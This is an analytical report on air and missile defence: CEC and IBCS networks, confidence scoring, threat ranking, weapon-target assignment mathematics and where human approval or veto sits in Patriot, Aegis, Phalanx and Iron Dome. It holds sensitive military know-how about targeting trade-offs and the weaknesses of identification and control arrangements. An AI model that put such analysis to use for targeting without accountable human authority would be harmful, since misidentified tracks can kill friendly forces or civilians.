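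The Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) shares the raw measurements, so every unit receives the same data and calculates the same tracks for itself. Units also share IFF replies over the network, so one ship can use a reply that another received. A controlling unit can also send out a common set of identification rules, which all the units then apply. These rules are based on factors such as speed, IFF codes and position relative to borders and airways.

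A ship can fire at a target that its own radar has never detected, because another ship's radar supplies data precise and fast enough to guide the missile. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* calls this "essentially transparent" to the operators, because they work much as they would with their own radar. A person may therefore approve a shot based on data from a radar 30 or 40 miles away without doing anything differently.

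In 1994 the Navy tested CEC on five ships. Off Virginia, among dense civil and military traffic and with some jamming, all the ships built identical pictures. This tested consistency more than accuracy, since ships with the same data and rules will also make the same mistakes. Near Puerto Rico in June, the cruiser *Anzio* made the first engagement using another ship's data, supplied by the cruiser *Cape St. George*. The target was a fairly easy, high-flying drone, and the testers had stopped *Anzio* from reporting its own measurements so that it had to rely on the other ship. The laboratory that invented the system reported, without giving a count, that in harder trials against sea-skimming drones and jamming the missiles came close enough to destroy their targets "in almost all cases".

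By 2018 CEC was on more than 140 ships, aircraft and land units, according to the introduction to a reprint of an article by Bath (2002). In a March 2025 test, the cruiser *Chosin* and the destroyer *Mustin* tracked targets together using CEC. The *2025 Annual Report* of DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, states that the test revealed performance issues in both CEC and Aegis, the ships' combat system. Mechanical and electrical problems aboard *Chosin* cut the test short. DOT&E did not have enough data to judge CEC's effectiveness on three groups of ships, including those with the version of Aegis used in the test. The Navy expects to finish the tests in the 2028 financial year.

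### The Army's network

The U.S. Army is using the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) to connect Patriot radars and launchers, as well as smaller Sentinel radars, to shared control centres. Radio relays extend the network. *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (Pierce, 2025) describes the principle as "any-sensor, best-weapon". A Patriot crew could then use tracks from outside its own radar's sector.

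In a 2016 test of an early version, DOT&E found that workstations showed several false tracks when only one target aircraft was flying, and operators often struggled to find the real one. Exchanging data over Link 16 caused split tracks and problems over which unit should report them. The system had a 6 per cent chance of running for 72 hours without a failure that would stop the mission, against a requirement of 90 per cent. Workstations froze, and a typical repair took 13 minutes, many times longer than the flight of a 40 km rocket. When a relay failed, operators lost the use of the radar or launcher connected to it.

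IBCS did better in later tests. In August 2020, it defeated its targets even after a jammer knocked out one of seven relays, according to Defense News' *Army missile defense battle command system takes out cruise missile threats* (2020). An Army official told the outlet that IBCS would let crews fire fewer than the usual two interceptors at each incoming missile.

Further tests in 2021 and 2022 included three missile flights, and the Army received approval for full-rate production in April 2023. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* says the tests were adequate to judge the system but gives the verdict only in a classified report. In the next edition, DOT&E concluded that a November 2023 test campaign was inadequate because the simulation tools for a new radar were immature.

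On 2 October 2025, soldiers using IBCS tracked two manoeuvring cruise missiles and destroyed each with the first interceptor. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a system that worked only half the time would destroy both in one test out of four. With only two missiles, the test was also an easy one for matching reports to tracks, which gets harder as more objects fly close together. Simulations could test that more cheaply, but problems with them delayed this round of testing as well.

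In Israel's rocket-warning network, the predicted landing area narrows within seconds because of the weighted average. The first estimate, based on the launch alone, has a large error, so the radar measurements soon get most of the weight.

### Confidence scores

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies for AI software to fuse data on space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the system would combine radar data with live video, satellite images and intelligence reports. The unit said existing tools have trouble telling closely spaced objects apart and keeping their models of threats up to date.

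The request allows at most five seconds, and preferably two, between receiving data and displaying the result. Five seconds matter little for an intercontinental missile that coasts for 20 minutes or more. The same delay would use up most of the seven seconds a ship might have against a supersonic missile, but the request does not cover that kind of defence.

The software must also attach a confidence score to each alert. The Pentagon wants alerts that can support an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or an automated process. A score is useful only if it reflects how likely the alert is to be correct. Scores from a learned classifier, a program that learns to identify objects from labelled examples, may not do so.

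Suppose a classifier flags 90 per cent of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of friendly ones. If half of the tracks in its training data were hostile, 95 per cent of its alerts on that data were correct, and its designers might attach that score to each alert. If only 5 per cent of the tracks in the sky are hostile, 1,000 tracks would produce about 45 correct alerts and 48 false ones. Slightly more than half of the alerts scored at 95 per cent would then be wrong, even though the classifier would be as good at telling hostile tracks from friendly ones as before. The designers can correct the score if they know the proportion of hostile tracks, but that proportion can change suddenly when a war starts.

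Grigoraș and Mușat propose training such software on classified archives of past air tracks. They argue that humans cannot match AI's precision, speed and consistency at this work, but they offer no test results. Because the archives contain only past tracks, a new enemy drone may resemble something harmless in them, and the classifier may then misidentify it with high confidence.

### What the operator sees

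Operators see little of this uncertainty. According to Grigoraș and Mușat, current decision aids for counter-drone crews mainly show a flat map, sometimes with sounds for new contacts or possible threats. A typical military display shows each track as a symbol whose shape or colour indicates its identity. The symbol is usually the same size whether the position is accurate to within 45 m or 2 km. It may not show whether six radars agree on the track or one radar lost it ten seconds ago. It also may not show that the software nearly chose a different pairing when two aircraft crossed.

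Designers can show operators more about where a track came from and how certain it is. In the 1994 CEC tests, most tracks carried a symbol meaning "unknown assumed friendly", and the target drone had one meaning "unknown assumed enemy". A trained operator can at least tell from the word "assumed" that the identity is provisional. Operators could also look up a track's history, the sensors that contributed to it and the identification rules in force. For a ballistic missile, the screen showed the predicted impact point with a region of uncertainty around it.

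Looking up the details takes time, though, and drawing a region of uncertainty around each of 50 drones could make the screen unreadable. Identity is even harder to show, because a label such as "hostile" turns a probability into a yes or no. If the rules allow an aircraft to be labelled hostile because it is silent, an operator could see the same symbol for an aircraft that has just fired a missile and for a silent one that is twice as likely to be friendly as hostile.

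## How does the computer choose which threats to shoot at?

Once the tracks have labels, threat evaluation ranks those that may be dangerous, and weapon assignment matches interceptors to them. Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, call threat evaluation poorly defined, whereas researchers have studied weapon assignment for decades. They add that developers usually keep how real systems work secret, so published methods may differ from those in any particular weapon.

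### Ranking the threats

Hammond (2017) sorts the evidence of a threat into proximity, capability and intent in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, a report for Australia's defence research agency.

The computer judges proximity mostly from a track's position, speed and course. It uses these to find the track's closest point of approach, where the object will pass nearest to the defended ship or site if neither changes course. It then adds the time the object needs to reach that point to the time it would need to turn there and fly straight to the ship or site. Hammond calls this sum the "time before hit".

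Suppose two aircraft are flying at 250 m/s near a stationary ship. Aircraft A is 20 km away and heading straight for the ship, so its time before hit is 80 seconds. Aircraft B is 10 km away and will pass the ship at a distance of 8 km. It will reach its closest point in 24 seconds and would need another 32 to reach the ship from there, so its time before hit is 56 seconds. By this measure B is the more urgent threat, even though it may be an airliner on its usual route. Both times assume a constant course and speed, so they can change suddenly when an aircraft turns. An unguided rocket can't turn, so its predicted impact point is a better guide.

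Capability is the damage the object could do, which depends on its type, its weapons and their range. A jet whose missiles can reach 50 km doesn't have to come near the ship, so what matters is the time until it can fire.

Intent is the hardest to judge. The clues include an active fire-control radar, a missing IFF reply, odd manoeuvres and the political situation. Roux and van Vuuren point out that such evidence may be spread over a wide area and a long time, and may matter in ways the software's designers did not foresee.

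Hammond reports that combat systems commonly use if-then rules to combine these clues. One sample rule gives threat level 3 to an aircraft that has no flight plan and is not manoeuvring evasively. Such rules are quick and easy to check, but they treat uncertain sensor data as a yes or no.

A Bayesian network works with probabilities instead. In Hammond's example, there is a 90 per cent chance that an aircraft is capable of an attack. If it is capable, the chance of hostile intent is 70 per cent, and if not, 20 per cent. After weighting each combination of capability and intent, the network gives a 66 per cent probability that the aircraft is a threat. If the chance of hostile intent in a capable aircraft were 35 per cent rather than 70, the result would be about 38 per cent. No sensor measures that chance directly, so someone has to estimate it from experience or intelligence.

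Hammond prefers a third method, the evidential network, because it can leave part of a belief unassigned. Suppose an officer is between 70 and 90 per cent confident that an active fire-control radar means a missile launch. The network assigns 0.7 to a launch and 0.1 to no launch, and leaves 0.2 unassigned. It can therefore distinguish complete ignorance from even odds, but the mathematics is more complicated.

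The systems that Roux and van Vuuren describe rank unknown aircraft along with hostile ones, so an aircraft can be near the top of the list before anyone has identified it.

### Assigning the interceptors

Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, give the standard objective, which is to choose the assignment that minimises

Σⱼ *V*ⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)^*x*ᵢⱼ

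Here *V*ⱼ is the value of threat *j*, usually a measure of the harm it could do, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that interceptor *i* would destroy it. *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the computer assigns that interceptor to that threat and 0 otherwise. The product is the probability that every shot assigned to the threat misses. Multiplying it by the threat's value and adding up the results for all the threats gives the expected loss. Each interceptor can go to only one threat.

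Take two threats worth 10 and 3, and three interceptors that each have an 80 per cent chance of a hit:

| Shots at the threat worth 10 | Shots at the threat worth 3 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 × 0.008 + 3 = 3.08 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.04 = 2.12 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 + 3 × 0.008 = 10.02 |

The best plan is to fire two shots at the larger threat and one at the smaller. The first shot at the larger threat cuts the expected loss by 8, but the second cuts it by only 1.6, because it helps only if the first misses. The first shot at the smaller threat cuts the expected loss by 2.4, so it takes priority over the second shot at the larger one.

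If the interceptors are identical, the computer can find the best plan by repeatedly choosing the shot that reduces the expected loss most. If they differ, giving the best interceptor to the highest-ranked threat and then moving down the list can produce a much worse plan. Suppose two threats are worth 10 and 9. A long-range interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the first and an 80 per cent chance of stopping the second, while a short-range one has chances of 80 and 10 per cent. Working down the list assigns the long-range interceptor to the first threat and the short-range one to the second, for an expected loss of 9.1. Swapping them reduces the expected loss to 3.8. Naeem, Masood and colleagues (2009), in *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm*, criticised the systems of their day for working target by target in this way.

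There are also reasonable alternatives to the standard objective. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies three: clearing the attack as fast as possible, maximising the chance of stopping everything by a deadline, and wasting as few shots as possible before that deadline. In the example with threats worth 10 and 3, the chance of stopping both is 77 per cent whichever of them gets the second shot. A commander who cares only that nothing gets through would have no reason to prefer either plan, although their expected losses are 1.0 and 2.12.

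The choice of targets also depends on whether value is assigned to the threats or to the places they are attacking. Suppose three missiles are heading for each of two airfields, one hit would close an airfield, and the defence has three interceptors. If every missile has the same value, firing one interceptor at each of any three missiles scores the same under the standard objective. But splitting the interceptors between the airfields leaves at least one missile unopposed at each, so both close. Using all three to protect one airfield gives it a 51 per cent chance of staying open. Naeem and colleagues call this a preferential defence and warn that it is highly sensitive to uncertain data. It requires, among other things, knowing which airfield each missile is heading for.

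### When the numbers grow

Twenty different interceptors can be assigned to 10 threats in 10²⁰ ways. A computer that checked a billion assignments a second would need over 3,000 years to check them all. The problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. Pytlak and colleagues write that solving the basic form of the problem with 200 weapons and 200 targets takes at least several tens of minutes.

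They get round this in two main ways. The first is to take logarithms, which turns the product of miss probabilities into a sum, and replace the remaining curve with a few straight lines. Standard software can then solve the problem with a small error. The second is to work with "patterns", each a set of interceptors that might fire at one threat. There are far too many patterns to list, so the program starts with a few good ones and adds others only if they could reduce the expected loss. It can still find the exact optimum.

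On a desktop computer, the pattern method solved a case with 200 interceptors and 200 targets in about a tenth of a second. With 10,000 of each, it took about three minutes. Cases with more interceptors than targets can be much slower. For example, 7,500 interceptors against 5,000 targets took nearly 20 minutes. But 50 against 50 took a hundredth of a second, so computing time is no longer the main difficulty for a battery facing 50 drones. It is harder to know what inputs to use, because the hit probabilities and values are estimates and new threats may appear after the computer has made its plan.

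Simple rules may then be good enough. Chen and colleagues consider a defence that fires in rounds and learns the results only after each one. If the threats are equally hard to hit, spreading the shots evenly over the surviving threats is the best policy for all three of their objectives. If some are harder to hit than others, an even spread takes only a limited number of extra rounds to clear the attack, however large it is, provided the number of shots per round grows at least in proportion to the number of threats. An even spread does not require hit probabilities, which is useful for a crew facing an unfamiliar drone, because they could only guess at its hit probability. However, these objectives leave out the value of what each threat is attacking.

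### Programs that learn to assign

Another approach is to train a neural network beforehand on many simulated problems. Training takes a long time, but the finished network can propose an assignment quickly. *ARMATA* (2026) describes how such networks can learn by reinforcement, receiving a score for each attempted solution, so nobody has to supply the correct answers.

Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, trained a network to direct four weapons against 50 attacking drones. The drones headed for an area with three protected zones, which Palmas valued at 2, 5 and 10. The simulated sensors correctly recognised a medium-sized explosive charge only 40 per cent of the time. In 500 simulated attacks, the drones did an average of 40.7 per cent of the maximum possible damage when the network chose the targets, compared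 with 52.1 per cent when a hand-written rule chose them.

The improvement may be due as much to the rule's weaknesses as to the network's strengths. The published formula divides a drone's distance from each zone by the zone's value and radius, then adds the results. A lower total means a more urgent target. This gives the most weight to the least valuable zone, so a drone directly over the most valuable zone would rank as less urgent than an equally powerful one over the least valuable. The formula also leaves out where each weapon is pointing, although turning towards a new target takes time. Palmas did not compare the network with an optimisation method like the one Pytlak and colleagues used. The drones followed paths fixed in advance, and there was no field test. Palmas proposes using the network to advise human operators.

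Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to assign interceptors to targets. In a two-dimensional simulation, ten interceptors destroyed ten non-manoeuvring targets. Conventional algorithms did about as well. The result is weak evidence that the model can assign weapons. In the published procedure, a conventional algorithm made the first assignment and the model had instructions in its prompt to keep it unless a change was clearly better, so a program that repeated the first assignment might have done as well.

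Each answer took one to two seconds, a large part of the seven seconds that a ship might have against a supersonic missile. Newer language models are much more capable, but a solver can already find the best plan for 50 threats in a hundredth of a second. Language models might be more useful for judging intent, where the evidence is varied and hard to put into a formula, though this simulation did not test that.

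### Which rockets Iron Dome ignores

For Iron Dome, the first choice is whether to fire at a rocket. Its radar tracks the rocket as it climbs. The control centre uses that track to predict where the rocket will land, and compares that point with the areas people have marked for protection. In August 2011, for example, Iron Dome intercepted two of four rockets fired at the city of Ashkelon and did not fire at the other two, which were heading for unpopulated areas. There were no reports of injuries or damage.

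The prediction has to be precise. Without air resistance, a rocket's range grows with the square of its launch speed, so for a rocket that travels 40 km, a 1 per cent error in the measured speed moves the predicted impact point by about 800 m. A half-degree error in the measured direction moves it about 350 m to one side.

Suppose a rocket's predicted impact point is 1 km outside a town and the typical error is 800 m. If the errors follow a bell curve, the rocket has about an 11 per cent chance of hitting the town. An interceptor with an 80 per cent chance of success would prevent, on average, about 8 per cent of the damage that a hit would do. If the typical error falls to 200 m a few seconds later and the predicted point doesn't move, the chance of hitting the town is practically zero and the defence can save the interceptor. Someone has to decide beforehand how much risk to accept at the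 edges of the protected areas.

It is hard to judge from published figures how accurate these predictions are. The Jerusalem Post reported in 2011 that Iron Dome had destroyed its target 75 per cent of the times it fired, and in 2012 that it had shot down 90 per cent of rockets from Gaza that would have landed in populated areas. Both figures are interception rates, and the system's own predictions help determine which rockets are included in them.

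Suppose a system classifies 40 of 100 rockets as dangerous and destroys 36 of them, a success rate of 90 per cent. If five of the 60 rockets it ignored land in towns, it has stopped at most 36 of 45 dangerous rockets, or 80 per cent. Investigators can check where the ignored rockets fell, but it is much harder to check whether a destroyed rocket would have landed in a field.

### Two at once, or one at a time

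The 2011 report also said that Iron Dome usually fired two interceptors at each rocket. A typical battery has three or four launchers with 20 interceptors each, so at that rate it could engage 30 to 40 rockets before reloading.

If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting and the misses are independent, both shots in a two-shot salvo will miss 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Shoot-look-shoot has the same failure rate but requires the second shot only one time in five, so it uses an average of 1.2 interceptors per rocket instead of 2. A battery with 80 interceptors could therefore engage about 67 rockets instead of 40.

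The saving depends on having time for a second flight. Return to the ship that first detects a sea-skimming missile at 27.6 km and has interceptors that fly at 800 m/s. Suppose it must destroy the missile at least 3 km away, and that judging the first shot and launching another takes 5 seconds. The table shows how long after detection the ship can wait before firing its first interceptor:

| Missile speed | Shoot-look-shoot | Two-shot salvo |
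|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 66 seconds | 78 seconds |
| 900 m/s | 5 seconds | 24 seconds |

Against the slower missile, a crew that receives permission after 60 seconds has time to fire one interceptor and then another. If permission comes after 70 seconds, the crew can keep the risk at 4 per cent only by firing two interceptors at once. If it can spare only one, the risk rises to 20 per cent. Against the faster missile, firing one at a time is hardly possible even without a human decision, because the 5 seconds available are less than the 8-second reaction time assumed earlier.

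Pytlak and colleagues ran larger simulations to measure the value of checking which targets had been destroyed before firing again. With 400 interceptors and 400 targets, firing in three stages and removing destroyed targets after each one roughly halved the expected loss compared with firing everything at once. With 20 interceptors and 80 targets, it made almost no difference, because there was little reason to fire two of so few interceptors at the same target. In these simulations the defence always knew which targets it had destroyed, and no new targets appeared after the first stage.

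Crews can misjudge a result. If they mistake one miss in 20 for a hit, the chance that the rocket gets through rises from 4 to 4.8 per cent. A larger problem for both methods is that misses may share a cause. If half of all misses come from something that would defeat any interceptor of that type, such as a decoy, the chance that two interceptors both miss is about 11 per cent. A crew that looks between shots may notice the problem and switch to a different weapon, but it is too late to switch once both interceptors are in the air.

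### The judgments inside the formula

The computer can find the best assignment only for the numbers it has, and people supply many of those numbers, often well before the attack. Cambridge Pixel's *TEWA*, a commercial product for threat evaluation and weapon assignment, has a database of assets and their priorities, and the customer can adjust how it scores threats. Naeem and colleagues include a threshold that a track must pass before the assignment process begins, and the status of each weapon, such as hold or free.

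How much a value matters depends on how many interceptors there are. In the example with three interceptors and a threat worth 10, the best plan stays the same whether the other threat is worth 0.5 or 9. With only two interceptors, the best plan fires one at each threat if the smaller threat is worth more than 2, but fires both at the larger threat if the smaller is worth less than 2. A planner who lowers a depot's value from 2.5 to 1.5 may therefore have decided, without quite realising it, to leave the depot undefended in a heavy attack.

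The standard formula also has no penalty for shooting down a friendly aircraft. It treats every target as something to destroy, so protecting friendly and civilian aircraft depends on identifying them earlier and on the rules about which tracks the computer may consider. If an unknown aircraft enters the calculation with a positive value, destroying it counts as a gain.

The basic formula also keeps no interceptors in reserve. Pytlak and colleagues note that their model eventually uses every interceptor while any target survives, and they suggest adding a penalty for each shot. In the example, the defence would still fire all three interceptors with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 2, it would keep one in reserve, because the second shot at the larger threat is worth only 1.6. With a penalty of 3, it would fire once at the larger threat and not at all at the smaller one, leaving two interceptors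 unused. The right penalty depends on what the enemy will send next and when new interceptors will arrive, both of which a commander may have to estimate before the first attack begins.

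## Where is human authorisation placed?

The computer's assignment is only a proposal until the weapon's release is authorised, either by a person approving that shot or by a choice someone made earlier, such as an operating mode, a written rule or the position of a key. Many systems allow more than one of these, so the same launcher can need approval for each shot one day and fire by itself the next.

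Public accounts of these arrangements are patchy. Watts and Bode (2021) gathered open sources on 28 systems for their *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*. They warn that many technical details are secret, that some of the published information on automation is vague or contradictory, and that outsiders cannot be sure which rules of engagement crews follow. A manufacturer's brochure may list a system's automated functions without showing which of them crews are willing to use.

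### Patriot

In a 1987 manual, the U.S. Army describes two separate settings for Patriot. Engagement can be automatic or semi-automatic, and identification can be automatic or manual. A crew could therefore approve every shot and still leave identification to the computer. The operator would then be approving a shot at a target the computer had marked hostile, without having judged whether it was friend or foe.

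In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains the system's engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system will not fire unless the operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it. The operator may also abort a missile in flight, but the example ship's interceptor would take only 12.5 seconds to fly 10 km, and in that time someone has to notice the mistake, be sure of it and act.

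Patriot's semi-automatic mode was a modest advance on its predecessor, Hawk. But one of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, and once a person had given the go-ahead, the computer ran the battle. Patriot works much lower down, among friendly jets and civil traffic, where the computer is more likely to misclassify a track.

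Hawley's main criticism is that automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few "decision leverage points" where operators can influence the logic while it is running. A crew might, for example, want the system to pause whenever only one radar reports an object. The "engage hold" order lets a crew exempt a particular target, but only if someone picks out the doubtful track before the system fires at it. Hawley also mentions an automatic mode for tactical ballistic missiles, so crews can apparently limit automatic fire to one class of target, but this doesn't protect a friendly jet that the computer misclassifies as a missile.

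When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley accepts that a ballistic missile engagement is too complex and too fast for operators to take part in each step, though they can supervise it and perhaps stop it.

### Aegis

On American cruisers and destroyers, the crew makes much of the human decision before a fight, by entering if-then rules into the Aegis combat system. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a U.S. Navy commander, describes these rules, which are called "doctrine statements". They sort tracks by position, speed, course, identity, IFF reply and whether the object is in the air, on the surface or under water. The crew writes them for the threats it expects and should update them when the ship moves to another region.

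Suppose a statement covers any air track that is within 25 km, inbound, faster than 250 m/s, below 50 m and silent when interrogated. A sea-skimming missile meets all five conditions, but so does a friendly jet returning low and fast with a failed transponder.

After such a match, Aegis can choose a weapon and launch it without further human action, or the crew can write in a pause for approval. Because each statement applies only to the tracks that match it, a crew could in principle handle one type of threat manually, have the computer prepare shots against a second and let it fire automatically at a third. The statements that ships use on operations are largely secret.

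According to Montgomery, the Navy normally puts a deliberate human break before firing. It does this through doctrine statements and a keyed switch, the Fire Inhibit Switch, which disables the ship's vertical missile launchers. The commanding officer normally makes the decision to fire and can delegate some responsibilities to the tactical action officer.

Montgomery thinks this practice is becoming dangerous. The paper opens with a fictional destroyer in the South China Sea that has its launchers locked and an operator in the loop. Supersonic missiles hit it within five seconds of the general alarm. The case is invented, so it is not evidence of how likely this is, but the switch's effect on interception distance can be estimated. If someone needs five seconds to reach the key and turn it, the example ship intercepts a missile flying at 300 m/s 1.1 km closer to itself, and one flying at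 900 m/s 2.1 km closer.

A captain can avoid that drawback by unlocking the launchers when tension rises, before any missile appears. But the launchers are then unlocked when a nervous crew is most likely to misread a track. The crew can also do little about a badly written statement once a supersonic missile appears on the horizon, because the missile arrives in 30 seconds, which is too short to rewrite and check the statement.

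### Guns and missiles for the last few kilometres

The Phalanx gun has its own search and tracking radars and, in automatic mode, can detect a target and fire at it without an operator. The crew's main decision is whether to put the gun in that mode. On the *Stark*, the gun was only on standby when the first missile hit, so it did not engage the missile.

The land-based version protects bases that friendly helicopters may also be using. A mortar round fired from 2 km away is in the air for about 20 seconds. Once the radar has formed a track, a soldier probably has time to answer at most one question, such as whether a friendly aircraft is in the line of fire. Public descriptions tend to be unclear about whether the soldier's answer is an approval or a veto, which determines whether the gun fires if the soldier doesn't answer.

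Goalkeeper, a Dutch gun with the same job, has a range of about 2 km. Its manufacturer, Thales, says it carries out the whole process automatically, including choosing the next target. Watts and Bode give its response time as five to six seconds. A missile covers the last 2 km in 6.7 seconds at 300 m/s and in 2.2 seconds at 900 m/s. A person can switch the gun on or off beforehand, or intervene while the missile is farther away, but does not have time to make a considered decision once the missile is within range.

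Such descriptions can leave the human operator's role unclear, as they do for Russia's AK-630M naval gun. The catalogue cites one source for the statement that a human operator supervises the gun from a command centre, and another for the statement that it is "completely automatic" and needs no human supervision. Russia's arms exporter, Rosoboronexport, says of a newer version that in automatic mode everything is automated except filling and loading the ammunition belts. These statements may all be true, because an operator could supervise the gun even if it doesn't need supervision.

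Watts and Bode conclude that the operator of Crotale NG, a French short-range missile system with a reported response time of six seconds, has only a time-restricted veto. That is plausible at such speeds, but the passage they quote in support describes the operator's ability to override the software's choice of sensor, not to stop a shot.

### Iron Dome

Accounts of Iron Dome contradict one another on whether a person approves each shot. Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* reports that the software calculates more than 800 possible interceptions for each threatening rocket within a few seconds and submits the best one to the operator for approval. Firing starts as soon as the operator approves it. The operator can also choose another of the proposed plans, or override the system and assign a particular weapon. Israel Today also reports that soldiers always make the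 final decision, and that one of them pushes a firing switch.

Mosaic's *How Israel's Breakthrough Missile-Defense System Came to Be* (2018), by contrast, reports that the developers gave the decision to fire to the machine, because short-range rockets and mortars from Gaza would leave less than 15 seconds to make it. Five soldiers would monitor the system from a trailer, but they would have no time to push a "Fire!" button.

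An Iron Dome officer gives a third account in The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control the pace of war*. The officer says that some incidents leave only three to five seconds to consider everything and fire, that others leave longer, and that operators can tell which from the rocket's trajectory. This is probably the best guide to wartime practice because it comes from someone who did the job, whereas Mosaic's account describes how the developers meant the system to work. All three accounts could be right if crews keep an automatic mode in reserve for the shortest flights, but that is a guess.

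Even if a person does approve each shot, in three to five seconds an operator could check that the rocket is marked as a threat and that no friendly aircraft is close to its path, but little else. At four seconds per decision, one operator can approve seven shots in half a minute. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, regard this kind of hurried, minimal role as control in name only.

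Israel's longer-range systems seem to leave more of the decision to people. In Ynet's *'There are nights we'll never forget'*, a member of an Arrow crew says civilians don't realise how much people are involved in every decision, down to the officer "operating the button". An Israeli Patriot officer told Ynet about seeing an unidentified target approach and radioing the air force commander, Amir Eshel, for permission to fire. Eshel agreed, and the officer pressed the launch button. The officer said such an event lasts 10 to 45 seconds.

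### Five ways to place the decision

These systems place human authorisation in five main ways, which crews often combine:

| Placement | What it protects against | Time it costs during an attack | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each shot | Mistakes that a person can recognise from the display | A few seconds per shot, more if shots queue | The operator answers too late, or approves without checking |
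| Veto within a window | Mistakes obvious enough to spot quickly | None, unless someone objects | The window closes before anyone understands the problem |
| Approval beforehand of a zone, period or class of target | Delay, and hasty decisions under fire | Almost none | Circumstances change, or something harmless fits the rule |
| Physical gate, such as a firing key or launchers on standby | Accidental and unintended launches | The seconds needed to open it | It is closed when the missile arrives, or someone opens it without realising what will follow |
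| Authority kept at a higher headquarters | Escalation, and errors due to a narrow local view | A call and a reply, perhaps 10 to 45 seconds | The link breaks, requests queue, or headquarters sees the same false track |

Approval and veto differ most when the operator does nothing. Suppose a system proposes 100 shots, 90 at real threats and 10 at friendly aircraft. The operator always judges correctly but is too late in one case out of five. If each shot needs approval, the system fails to fire at 18 threats and fires at no friendly aircraft. If the operator has only a veto, the system fires at all 90 threats and at two friendly aircraft. With 10 threats and 90 friendly aircraft, the system fails to fire at two threats under approval, but fires at 18 friendly aircraft under veto.

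In general, let *h* be the share of proposed shots that are aimed at real threats and *f* the share of cases in which the operator is too late. As before, *M* is the harm of letting a threat through and *W* the harm of a wrongful shot. The expected harm per proposal is *fhM* with approval and *f*(1 − *h*)*W* with a veto. The veto is the less harmful arrangement when

*h* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

This is the same threshold as for firing at a single object, because when the operator is late the system follows its default, which under a veto is to fire. It is a good reason to prefer a veto against ballistic missiles and approval against aircraft. The *f* cancels out, so the choice doesn't depend on how slow the operator is, provided the operator is equally slow in both arrangements. That assumption may favour the veto too much, since someone who only watches may take longer to react than someone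 who has to approve every shot.

Human approval given in advance is the fastest arrangement, and it can cover identification as well as firing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), doctrine for all the American services, notes that aircraft carriers, Aegis ships and Patriot can all identify tracks automatically. This reduces operators' work when there are many tracks, but a mistaken identification can lead to attacks on friendly forces or civilians, or protect an enemy. Another method, which the Joint Chiefs call "guilt by association", gives one aircraft's identity to others flying with it, so one mistake can put a whole formation at risk.

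Commanders may knowingly accept such risks. In a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles that might carry nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, the Joint Chiefs think it may be necessary to rely on weaker identification so that nothing gets through. Verney and Vinçotte (2021), in *Human-On-the-Loop*, would go further and take people out of the loop altogether in some missile defence, on the grounds that nobody can exercise sound judgement at that tempo. They would restrict this to exceptional situations defined in advance, for a limited time, and to rule-based software that has passed extensive tests. (Both are retired French air force officers who work for Airbus, which has a commercial interest in military automation.)

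Human authorisation can also be placed at a physical gate, but what opening the gate authorises depends on the mode of the system behind it. According to Hawley, commanders during the 2003 invasion of Iraq wanted a second look before Patriot fired, so they had crews put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready, but at that moment the system would engage any track that already met its criteria. The order "Bring your launchers to ready" was therefore an order to fire, though it sounded like an order to prepare, and it led to one of that year's shootdowns of friendly aircraft.

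American doctrine separates preparing from firing. A unit with "commit authority" may send a fighter to intercept an aircraft, or have a battery track and target it, but needs further permission to engage. This saves time because preparations can continue while someone seeks permission. The separation works only if the equipment also keeps the two steps apart.

### Who may delegate, and why

The theatre commander normally delegates engagement authority to the area air defence commander, who may delegate it to regional or sector commanders. One reason to delegate it further is that a headquarters can handle only so many requests at a time. If six batteries ask for permission at once and one officer needs 15 seconds per request, the last battery waits 90 seconds for an answer. By then, a rocket fired from 40 km away would have completed most of its flight. The U.S. Army also has commanders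 consider how much they trust the subordinate who would receive the authority.

Commanders often have good reason to keep the decision to engage aircraft at a higher level. The Joint Chiefs describe a commander who delegates the authority to commit but keeps the authority to engage, to prevent a lower-level command from escalating a conflict by accident. An aircraft has a crew, may be civilian and may belong to a country that is not yet at war. There is also more time to decide, since an aircraft 100 km away flying at 250 m/s takes almost seven minutes to arrive. That may be enough to call it on the radio or send a fighter to look at it.

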